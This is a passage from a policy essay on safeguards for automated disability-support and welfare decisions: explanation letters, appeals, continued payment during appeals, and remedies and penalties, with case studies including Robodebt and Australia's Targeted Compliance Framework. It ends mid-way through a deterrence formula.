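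A drafter could write: "An agency may not treat human review as a safeguard until it has published tests of its own staff, at their normal workload, showing what share of the system's serious errors they correct and how many correct results they wrongly change. It must repeat the tests every year and after any major change to the system or to caseloads." If the staff fail, the agency should not be able to fix the problem by requiring another signature. It would have to fix the tool, hire more people, or have an officer decide each serious case before anyone sees the computer's answer.

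## Giving the person reasons and hearing appeals

Even well-tested officers will miss some wrong results, and the person affected is often the first to notice. Joan Pike, for example, knows how often she has bad days, but whether that helps her depends on what the agency tells her and what an appeal body can change.

### Two letters to Joan Pike

Both letters below are fictional. The bad one has faults that Machledt and Edwards describe in real US notices, where agencies often give a score without the facts behind it or tell applicants that their income is too high without giving the figure used.

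> Dear Ms Pike,
>
> After your recent assessment, an automated review scored your functional needs at 8. Under programme guidelines, we have adjusted your annual budget to $21,840 from 1 July. If you disagree, you may request a hearing within 30 days. We may recover the cost of services continued during a hearing.

Joan Pike can't tell from this letter, though every statement in it may be true, that she has lost ten hours a week, that dressing was one of the things that counted, or that the assessor recorded only a good morning. She does learn that appealing could leave her in debt, but not how large the debt might be.

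> Dear Ms Pike, we plan to cut your home care from 24 hours a week to 14 from 1 July. Your yearly budget would fall from $37,440 to $21,840. Nothing has changed yet. Our assessor visited you on 14 April and rated how much help you need with five activities, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most). The ratings were 2 for washing, 2 for dressing, 1 for eating, 1 for using the toilet and 2 for getting from bed to chair. A computer program added these ratings to get a score of 8. A score of 5 to 8 gives 14 hours, and 9 to 12 gives 24, so one more point for any activity would have kept you at 24 hours. The ratings describe the morning of the visit, and we have no record of how you manage on other days. We would like to know if your needs change from day to day. You can correct a rating, or ask an officer to set different hours because the score misses something about you. You can call Ana Ruiz on 555-0142,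 or someone can call for you. A doctor's note or a diary would help, but you can ask without one. If you still disagree, an independent panel can hear your appeal. If you ask us for an officer's review or an appeal by 30 June, you will keep your 24 hours until we have a final decision. You will not have to pay for those hours, even if you lose. You can have this letter in Easy Read, in large print, as audio or as a video in American Sign Language. If you ask for one of these, your time limit will start again on the day we send it. The Disability Advice Centre is independent of us and can help you free of charge on 555-0178.

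The sentence about one more point is probably the most useful, because it shows her which facts are worth checking. It was easy to write because the points table is short. With a complex model, hundreds of changes might alter the result, and many wouldn't help her. "You would have received more hours if you were 40" could be accurate, but she can't correct her age. The agency should pick facts it might have recorded wrongly. If someone is several points below the next band, the letter should show how many more points they would need to reach it.

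*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) proposes a good standard for such letters: the person and her adviser should be able to understand how the agency decided and what she must present to contest the decision. An agency can test this before launch by showing sample notices, including the parts that software fills in, to people who use the programme, as Machledt and Edwards suggest. It could ask 20 of them what is changing, why, and what they can do and by when. If several get it wrong, the letter needs rewriting.

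When a budget calculation has more parts, the decision letter needs to explain more. Australia's new disability budgets will combine 18 categories of support, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026). The agency will base some categories on quotes, others on set funding levels, and help with daily activities on an estimate of support hours. A participant who saw only the total could not tell which of these was wrong. The department's *NDIS rules* (2026) says the scheme's rules will set out the budget calculations so that anyone can see how they work. That is welcome, but each participant also needs to see her own numbers at each step.

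### Formats, supporters and advocates

Even the good letter would not help someone who cannot read it. US courts have long treated this as a matter of rights. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which Landau and colleagues quote, the Supreme Court required that a hearing be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". A later case applied the same idea to letters, which claimants must be able to understand.

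Easy Read uses short sentences, familiar words and pictures, mainly for people with intellectual disability. Agencies risk leaving out the reasons when they simplify. "Your support is changing. You can ask us to look again" is easy to read but no more useful than the bad letter. An Easy Read version for Joan Pike should still show the two numbers of hours, the five activities and the rating for each.

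Many deaf people who grew up signing read English as a second language, so they may need a video in their own sign language and an interpreter at the hearing. The video has to cover the individual decision, including details such as the assessor giving the applicant a 2 for dressing. A general film about how appeals work is cheaper, because an agency can make it once, but it would not include those details.

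Some people understand the explanation they are given but need help weighing their options. A supporter can explain the options and help the person say what she wants, but the decision remains hers. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes this approach, requiring states to give disabled people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. An advocate argues the person's case. A sister who is an excellent supporter may be a poor advocate, especially if she is also the unpaid carer who will have to cover the hours of care that were cut.

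Australia's plans go some way towards this. Participants will receive their assessment report in their preferred format and can bring a family member or advocate to the assessment, and interpreters will remain available. During the consultation, people asked for simple, fair and fast reviews and for plain-language guides to their plans, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules*. The department has promised Easy Read, translations and explainer videos for its future public consultations, but participants can't assume they will get the same for the letter setting their budget.

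Inaccessible letters can also lead to a new adverse decision. PWDA's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide by the advocacy organisation People with Disability Australia, explains that the agency will be able to suspend a participant's plan if it has made a reasonable effort to contact her and she has not properly answered its questions. PWDA has already heard of contact that may have ignored people's communication needs. A blind participant could lose her support for not answering a printed letter. An attempt to contact someone should count as reasonable only if it was in a format she can use.

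Advocates need funding before a new tool launches, because demand can rise quickly. Brennan and colleagues report that demand for advocacy services in Australian aged care rose by 50% after the new assessment tool arrived. Suppose an agency cuts support for 10,000 people, a quarter of them want an advocate's help, and each case takes eight hours. That is 20,000 hours of work. If each advocate can spend 1,600 hours a year on cases, helping everyone within a year would take 13 advocates.

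### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, the main test of whether a public agency has given someone a fair procedure comes from a disability benefits case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability insurance for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the government decided, mainly from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he was no longer disabled, and it stopped his payments without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

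1. how much the person stands to lose
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how far a further safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that disability insurance does not depend on financial need, that medical reports are a fairly reliable basis for a decision, and that he could get back pay if he won later. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

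The same test should usually favour someone in Joan Pike's position. Medicaid is for people on low incomes, so she probably cannot buy the missing care herself, and back pay cannot supply help that she needed last month. A rating of how well she dressed herself on one morning is weaker evidence than a specialist's report, and a phone call about her bad days would cost little and could correct the rating. Due process also governs the reasons an agency must give, and the plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* won on that ground. However, the test binds government bodies and mostly does not apply to a private insurer selling an ordinary policy.

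European law deals more directly with explanations. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated her creditworthiness too low. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, as the good letter does in its sentence about one more point. Publishing the Austrian job-service equation alone would not meet this standard, because most job seekers could not work out what it meant for them.

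The company that produced the score had claimed trade secrecy. The Court held that a business making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, although the person may wait a long time for the decision. The ruling applies to decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it may not cover an agency whose staff can really depart from a score.

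Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills that gap because it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III for a decision that significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not cover medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I, or a points table that falls outside the definition of AI. It depends on the high-risk classification, which the EU has postponed for Annex III, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

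The UK duty is older and does not depend on the technology. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, benefits regulations entitle people to a written explanation of any decision they have a right to appeal. If the first letter leaves out the reasons, the claimant can ask for them, normally within a month. The Social Security Act 1998 lets officials use computers to make decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for how those computers operate. However, claimants may not know that an automated tool was used. Campaigners had identified nine automated welfare tools by September 2025, and they rated six as having low transparency.

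All three of these European rules may require the claimant to request the explanation. That is easier for someone with a lawyer than for someone who has just lost the aide who opens her post. A rule for disability services should require the first letter to include the full reasons, whether or not the claimant asks for them.

It should also deal with agencies that send no letter at all. Under Australia's August 2026 amendments, a request to reassess a plan counts as refused if the agency has not decided within 90 days. The participant can then seek a review instead of waiting indefinitely, but she has to challenge a refusal that came without reasons. The agency should have to give its reasons within a week or two of her asking for the review.

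### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose an agency wrongly cuts support for 5,000 people. If 10% of them appeal, and 70% of those win, the calculation is:

5,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 350

The appeals restore support to 350 people and leave 4,650 without it. Of those, 150 appealed and lost, and 4,500 never appealed. A tribunal that made no mistakes would help only the 150 who lost. Better letters and more advocates could do more, but even if half of the 5,000 appealed and 90% of them won, 2,750 people would still go without support. Preventing half of the errors would spare 2,500 people both the cut and the need to appeal.

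The example is invented, but its appeal rate is realistic. KFF, a US health research organisation, analysed data that Medicare Advantage insurers report to the government and found that the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. The UK government publishes similar figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for people of working age. Of all PIP decisions up to March 2019, claimants had appealed about 10% and tribunals had overturned about 5%.

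| Scheme | Decisions counted | Appealed | Changed, as a share of appeals | Changed, as a share of decisions counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional agency | Wrong cuts only | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | All refusals of advance approval | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
| PIP, to March 2019 | All decisions, including awards | About 10% | About 50% | About 5% |

The real schemes cannot count only wrong decisions, because nobody knows which ones were wrong. Many people who accept a PIP decision are satisfied with it, so the 10% figure understates how often unhappy claimants appeal. Claimants were winning nearly three-quarters of PIP hearings in 2018–19. The figure of half is lower because it also includes appeals that were still waiting, or that ended early because the claimant withdrew or the government changed its decision.

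Like Idaho's 62%, the 81.7% is not an error rate for all decisions, and insurers reverse some refusals only because a doctor supplies a missing document. But even a low error rate among the 2.8 million unchallenged refusals would matter. If one in ten was wrong, there would be about 280,000 errors, nearly as many as the refusals insurers reversed.

Both sides in *Mathews v. Eldridge* cited reversal rates. The rate was 58.6% among decisions that people had appealed after an internal review, but only 3.3% among all decisions. The Court noted that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness. The 58.6% figure exaggerates the errors because it covers only people who chose to appeal. Using the 3.3% figure means assuming that everyone who gave up was correctly refused, which is probably the worse mistake in a programme for disabled people.

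Australia's figures are harder to compare. The Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS Insights 2025 2026* reports a surge in NDIS appeals to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024. These appeals have usually settled before a hearing, so a success rate is of little use unless it includes settlements. The surge could be due to worse decisions or to participants knowing their rights better, and it doesn't show what share of people with inadequate plans ever challenge them.

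People have ordinary reasons for not appealing. Landau and colleagues mention the cost of a lawyer, the shortage of free legal help, confusing paperwork and time away from work or caregiving. Losing care also makes appealing harder. Joan Pike would have to prepare her case during weeks when she cannot always get out of bed.

Appeals are still useful as a warning. Landau and colleagues suggest that many challenges may mean a system needs to be redesigned or even withdrawn. The agency has to study what the successful appeals have in common. In the UK, *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, found no apparent process in the benefits department for learning why tribunals so often overturn its decisions. If 40 of the 350 successful appeals concern people with fluctuating conditions, the agency should look for the same fault among the 4,650, who otherwise won't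 benefit from those appeals. A low number of appeals should not reassure the agency, because few people will appeal if they can't understand the tool's letters.

### A new amount or a new assessment

Some appeal bodies can replace a wrong result with the right one, while others can only send the case back. NDIS appeals currently allow replacement, but they are about to be limited mostly to sending cases back.

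For plans already in force, the legal test is whether each support is reasonable and necessary for the participant. If she disagrees with the agency, she can ask for an internal review, usually within three months, and then go to the tribunal. The Queensland Law Handbook (2025) confirms that decisions approving a participant's supports can be reviewed. The tribunal has the agency's powers, so it can decide for itself that she needs, say, 30 hours of help instead of 20.

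From April 2027, new plans will work differently. Under section 32K of the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), the total funding "must be worked out by applying the information in the needs assessment report" through a method in the scheme's rules. That text dates from November 2025, before the August 2026 Act. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the Senate's final amendments lists no new power for the tribunal to set a different amount.

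The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) says that the tribunal's legal role will not change, because it will still take the place of the official who made the decision. But Brennan and colleagues argue that the tribunal will no longer be able to vary a plan directly and can only order another assessment.

Both descriptions are largely right. The tribunal keeps all the official's powers, but the official will no longer be able to choose the amount. Brennan and colleagues slightly understate what the tribunal can still do. It can correct a misapplied method and change decisions about funding periods or who manages the money. It can also have all or part of the assessment redone, and under section 32L it must do so if satisfied that a replacement is needed, subject to the rules. But it apparently cannot find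 that an accurate assessment and a correct calculation still leave someone with too little support.

In Joan Pike's case, a tribunal of the first kind could read her neurologist's letter and restore the 24 hours, while a tribunal of the second kind would send her back for another interview. If two days in seven are bad, and the assessor again records only the day of the visit, she has about a 29% chance of getting the right budget. With two new assessments, the chance that at least one falls on a bad day is only 49%. Asking about other days could improve her chances considerably, but only if the form has a place for the answer and the formula uses it.

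A replacement assessment can also lower a participant's assessed needs. This is defensible in principle, since the first assessment may have been too generous. But the participant cannot appeal against the assessment separately from the plan, so she has to risk her whole budget to correct one answer, unless the tribunal agrees to redo only part of the assessment.

Landau and colleagues recommend that anyone contesting an automated decision should be able to raise relevant factors that the tool left out. If the law entitles people to "medically necessary" care, for example, a tool's checklist should not become the only way to prove necessity. Australia avoids this principle by writing the method into law, so a factor missing from the method has no legal weight, however much it affects someone's life. But the Act requires the minister to be satisfied that the rules adequately take account of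 the variety of factors that affect people's needs. A participant might be able to challenge the rules in court on that basis, though that would be far harder than appealing a decision about her own hours.

Internal review may have a gap too. Brennan and colleagues pointed out that, under the original bill, only the chief executive could replace an automated decision, while the existing Act bars the chief executive from reviewing their own decisions. They asked whether a participant could still get an internal review. According to PWDA, the government says that participants keep their review rights under the amended law and that matters requiring judgment must go to a human. If so, the original clause on automating discretion was changed. The question about the tribunal remains open, though, because calculating a budget by a fixed method requires little judgment.

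The new rules will determine when the agency must arrange a replacement assessment, but they are not yet settled. The department was asking the public until 14 October 2026 which circumstances should qualify, and it planned to release exposure drafts (draft rules for comment) later that year. Existing participants will move to the new plans gradually until December 2030, so for several years two people with the same needs could have quite different rights at the same tribunal.

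The government argues for the change mainly on grounds of consistency. It says the lack of a standard way to record people's needs has led to uneven decisions and more disputes, and that the current process can be difficult, costly and slow. A tribunal with unlimited discretion could also create a second, more generous scheme for people with lawyers. These are good reasons to give the tribunal written grounds for departing from the formula, such as the two in the model clause on overrides, but they do not justify making the tribunal repeat a calculation that everyone agrees was correct.

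A drafter could write: "The appeal body may replace the system's result with the correct one and does not have to use the system to do so. If the appeal body orders a new assessment, it must decide what support the person receives in the meantime. Before it lowers an award, it must warn the person and let them withdraw the appeal."

### Payment during the appeal

Someone who keeps her care until the hearing can wait for the right decision. The payer objects that it will spend money on people who turn out not to qualify, and that a free extension of care will encourage weak appeals.

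Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 1,000 people appeal against losing ten hours of care a week at $30 an hour, and each waits 13 weeks for a decision. Continuing their care during the appeals costs $3.9 million. If 700 of them win, $2.73 million of this pays for care they were entitled to anyway, and the other $1.17 million is unnecessary spending on those who lose. Without continued care, the 700 would together lose 91,000 hours of help, and no later payment could replace help they needed at the time, such as being turned over in bed. Protecting each of those hours costs the agency about $13 in unnecessary spending.

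If the promise of continued care attracted another 300 appeals and only 90 succeeded, the unnecessary spending would rise to about $2 million. Hearing every case in half the time would bring it back to about $1 million. Faster hearings are therefore a better way to deal with weak appeals than stopping care for everyone who appeals.

Many payers try to limit the cost by recovering it from people who lose. US Medicaid rules require a state to continue existing services if the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, but let the state claim the money back if she loses. If Joan Pike lost after 13 weeks of continued services, she would owe $3,900, roughly four months' income for someone living on the maximum federal Supplemental Security Income payment. Even with a 70% chance of winning, a person without savings might sensibly decide not to risk the debt. This threat mostly deters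 people who cannot afford to lose, so it does not separate strong cases from weak ones very well.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require the government to continue disability insurance payments until a hearing. Congress later found a fairer balance. Since the 1980s, people whom the government finds no longer disabled on medical grounds have had the option to keep their payments until a judge hears their appeal. If they lose, they may have to repay the money, but the government must consider waiving the debt if they appealed in good faith.

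Australia's August amendments improve its general protections against debt. The NDIS agency must explain how and why it decided to recover money, and the limit below which it can waive a small debt rises from $200 to $500. That limit would not help much after a long appeal. At the hourly cost of Joan Pike's care, ten disputed hours a week would add up to more than $500 before the end of the second week.

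It is less clear what funding participants have while they wait. Since October 2026, the agency has been cutting some community and skills budgets as it reassesses plans. People who need care around the clock can ask for extra funding if a cut leaves them without enough to maintain that care safely. The agency has up to 21 days to decide whether they are eligible and up to another 21 to decide whether to change the plan. PWDA warns that the government has not clearly explained whether they can get interim funding during this time. Someone who cannot be alone at night should have funding for that care however long the agency takes to decide.

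The fairest rule would continue existing support until the appeal body decides, and would recover the cost only from someone who knowingly gave false information. An agency that cannot afford this for every decision should at least guarantee it where a cut could cause injury, serious illness or a move into an institution. For smaller losses, it could follow the disability insurance model and waive repayment for anyone who appealed honestly. New applicants have no support to continue, so the appeal body needs the power to order temporary help for them, ideally within days.

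## Penalties and remedies when the rule is broken

Every safeguard that would help Joan Pike costs her agency money, and an agency short of money will be tempted to leave some out. Whether it does depends partly on what happens if someone finds out. The table lists nine possible consequences, ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest because reopening 10,000 cases can hurt an agency more than a small fine.

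| Consequence | Whom it reaches | What it repairs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the breach | Managers and ministers | Public ignorance of the problem | The agency waits for attention to fade |
| Correction order | The agency, for one case or for all | Decisions from now on | It may cover only the people who sued |
| Suspending the tool | The agency and its vendor | Nothing past, but it stops new errors | A second route to the same cut stays open |
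| Treating adverse decisions as invalid | Everyone cut without the safeguards | The right to the earlier service | New applicants have no earlier service |
| Reopening every affected case | People who never complained, too | Wrong results | It takes years if staff do it file by file |
| Compensation | People who lost something | Lost money, but not missed care | People don't claim, or can't prove their loss |
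| Fine | Whoever runs or sells the tool | Nothing directly | An agency may pay it by cutting services |
| Loss of contracts or funds | The vendor or the agency | Nothing directly | Clients lose the service as well |
| Personal liability | Senior officials or executives | Some public trust | It is slow and hard to prove |

Australia has tried most of these in two disputes over welfare payments.

### Robodebt

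Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used a method simple enough to do on paper. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the average with what she had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, she had to explain the difference, and if she didn't, the government treated her as owing a debt.

Averaging yearly income across fortnights gives wrong results for anyone whose income varies. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then become too ill to work for the other 13 fortnights, claim a benefit and correctly report no income. Her yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she was on the benefit.

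The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income might not fit the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

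The weaker remedies did not stop the scheme. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but each ruling helped only one person, and the government kept using the method for everyone else. The scheme also continued for more than two years after the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek recall in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. It also concluded that removing humans from the process was a key factor in the harm. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

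Its most valuable effect may have been to make thousands of documents public. The victims had not seen many of them when they settled their class action in 2021 for about $112 million. In 2024, two victims tried to reopen that settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the first, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. Of this, $475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

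People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without giving evidence. Most of those who repaid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what the government took, can get $1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which can pay up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If a debt contributed to someone's death, close relatives and partners who became ill as a result can also claim. Parliament exempted the payments from tax and income tests in September 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* and the bill tracker OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

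The option that needs no evidence is well designed because it spares people from proving what the government's own records already show. But claimants first had to register, and SBS reports that about 125,000 did, so at most 29% of the people with unlawful debts registered. After deducting the litigation funder's $35 million and some smaller costs, the compensation comes to about $3,500 per registered person. The last payments are due in July 2028, up to 13 years after the first debts.

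### What happened to the officials

Robodebt also shows how hard it is to hold individuals responsible. The Australian Public Service Commission announced in September 2024 that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Two former heads of the department accounted for 25 of those breaches. The commission could not punish them because they had left, but they must disclose the findings if asked when they seek public service work in the next five years. For the four people who were still public servants, the recommended sanctions included reprimands, fines and demotions, but one retired before any sanction took effect.

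The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its report on 11 March 2026. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two former senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

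The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors. It judged the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts could not hear key admissions made during its investigation. An inquiry that can compel people to answer is good at establishing what happened, but prosecutors may be unable to use those answers. A legislature that wants prosecutions has to let police collect evidence separately and early.

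The government took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". Her disappointment is understandable. The inquiries named those responsible at the top and exposed the evidence that led to the larger settlement, but they did not make anyone in charge suffer personally nearly as much as the victims had.

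### The Targeted Compliance Framework

The second Australian case concerns human judgment more directly, because Parliament had required it and the system kept operating without it. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. It also covers people in Inclusive Employment Australia, the employment service for disabled people.

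Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who repeatedly missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave officials a choice, so they had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding, but nobody changed the process to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments automatically and that these cancellations were contrary to law.

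The same 2022 law required the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated systems. More than three years later the department had not done so, and evidently no penalty in the law prompted it to act sooner. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026.

DEWR's head paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, but another 45 people still lost their payments under a different section of the law. The department did not pause cancellations under that section until 24 September. An order to suspend a tool should therefore forbid a result, such as any automated cancellation, and not just the use of one legal power or one piece of software.

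In March 2025 the department disclosed further failures affecting more than 10,000 people and paused more penalties, according to a campaign group's statement on Medianet (2025). The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that advocates at Economic Justice Australia estimate about 310,000 people unlawfully lost payments between 2020 and 2024. That is far more than the 964 cases, and the department does not seem to have confirmed the estimate. But it accepts that a software fault generally made one common type of cancellation happen too early from December 2020 onwards.

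By the end of 2025 the department had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each. That is close to four weeks of benefit, the time a person had to wait to be paid again after a cancellation for repeated failures. The repayments probably covered the missed benefit but little of the losses that followed, such as late fees or a lost tenancy. The Ombudsman's second report concluded that the approach to repairing the damage was not fair and reasonable.

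Under a newer scheme that began in October 2026, the department uses its records to find people who are likely to qualify and invites them to claim, which should reach more of them than waiting for complaints. A written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit itself, but according to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, larger claims need evidence, and the scheme does not pay for stress or humiliation alone. So someone who feared eviction for a month but kept her home may get only her back pay.

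These faults seem to be common across government. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (2026) examined four other agencies and found that they handled compensation defensively, secretively and slowly, and failed to look for people affected by large-scale errors.

Reopening cases one by one is very hard at this scale. If the advocates' estimate is right and each file takes an hour, 310,000 files would occupy 194 officers for a year, at 1,600 hours each. The Ombudsman suggested that the agencies plan for large-scale repair as well. An agency could repay everyone in a clearly affected group first, then use its officers' time for people who lost more.

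In December 2025 the government promised that a person would make any decision to reduce or cancel a welfare payment, as part of a package worth $44 million, according to The Point. In June 2026 Michael West Media's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline* (2026) reported that the computer system would be offline for several months. Two kinds of penalty restarted on 26 October, and the department expects the others to return in early 2027.

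The pause in penalties lasted more than two years, which is a serious remedy, and DEWR's head had promised to restart them only when satisfied that the systems worked lawfully. But The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports welfare groups' objection that legal questions remained open. The timing supports their objection, because penalties resumed in the same month that the department began inviting people to claim compensation, and before it had adopted the safeguards that Parliament required in 2022. A suspension order should set out what the agency has to prove before it can restart, and someone outside the agency should judge whether it has done so.

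### Suing a state and suing its officials

In the United States, disabled people have mostly had to enforce their rights in court. In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action against the director of TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, the plaintiffs challenged a computer system that ended people's health cover without considering some of the grounds on which they still qualified. In August 2024, more than four years after the case began, Judge Waverly Crenshaw held that the state had violated the Medicaid Act, the right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He wrote that nobody should need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get cover they are entitled to.

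A ruling like this can make a state change its system for everybody, which is much more than an individual appeal can do. But since *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), federal courts have generally been unable to order a state to pay past benefits out of its treasury, though they can order it to obey the law in future. Someone who spent a year buying her own medicine may have to recover the money through the state's procedures. State drafters can avoid this problem by writing repayment into state law and letting state courts order it.

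People can also seek money by suing the officials themselves. In *Elder v. Gillespie*, people whose home care had lapsed under the Arkansas programme sued the head of the state's human services department and other officials. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the claims against them in their official roles because the lapses were in the past. It let some of the claims against them personally continue, although they had argued for qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established.

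The decision allowed those claims to go ahead but did not find anyone liable. Still, it suggests where personal liability can work. The right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, so an official can hardly plead ignorance of it. It would be much harder to show that an official violated an established right by choosing a poor formula. A rule meant to make senior people answerable should therefore give them specific duties, such as signing a statement that nobody's care will stop without an officer's prior review.

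The Robodebt plaintiffs planned a similar claim, for misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that officials acted beyond their powers, and that the officials knew or were reckless about both this and the probable harm to people. The case settled before any court decided the claim. The plaintiffs expected that, if they won, the government would pay as the officials' employer. Personal liability often ends with the employer paying, which is good for victims, since few officials could pay half a billion dollars, but it removes much of the personal deterrent.

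### Fines and the loss of public money

The EU's AI Act has the largest fines of the laws discussed here. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its main duties as the provider or user of a high-risk system. For an insurer with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is €60 million. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Fines for banned uses of AI can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

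Giving misleading information to the authorities carries a fine of only up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This looks like a mistake, because a company that expects a 3% fine for its breach has a reason to lie and risk 1%. Robodebt shows that misleading an investigator can keep a harmful system running for years, so concealment should carry a higher fine than the original breach. The list of duties that carry the 3% fine also leaves out the right to an explanation in Article 86, although member states can set their own penalties for other breaches. None of this affects high-risk benefit tools until the duties covering them start to apply in December 2027.

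The Act lets each member state decide whether, and to what extent, authorities can fine public bodies. If a private insurer and a public care agency in the same city commit the same breach, only the insurer might therefore be fined. The Netherlands does fine public bodies. In 2021 its data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data about people who claimed childcare benefits. The state separately promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged in the wider scandal. This compensation clearly cost more than the fine, which equalled the payments to about 92 parents.

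Canada's penalties are smaller. Under the Accessible Canada Act, the Accessibility Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $250,000 for a violation and order compensation for pain and suffering, which the Act originally capped at $20,000. The Act covers federal bodies and federally regulated businesses such as banks, so it excludes most provincial home-care programmes. Because CAN-ASC-6.2 is still voluntary, ignoring it is not in itself a violation.

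In US health care, 2024 regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbid health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, these programmes have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use disability or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The definition of these tools extends beyond AI, so it may cover some points tables. A companion rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bars programmes from denying or limiting care on the basis of measures that value extending a disabled person's life less than extending someone else's. Court challenges to the 2024 rules and later proposals to revise them have centred on gender identity, but anyone relying on either rule should check the current text.

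The most severe penalty under both laws is the loss of federal funds. Taking Medicaid money away from a state would hurt patients first, so the threat is not very credible. Private lawsuits are more realistic, but in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022) the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs suing under these laws cannot recover damages for emotional distress. The plaintiff was a deaf and nearly blind woman whose physiotherapy provider had refused her a sign language interpreter. As a result of the ruling, someone too poor to replace the care she lost may have no bills to show a court, even though she suffered more than someone who paid for a private aide.

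### The deterrence sum

How large does a penalty have to be? Suppose an agency could save $40 million by making wrongful cuts, and the chance that anyone catches it is 20%. If S is the saving, p the chance of being caught and F everything the agency pays when caught, its expected gain is:

S − p × F

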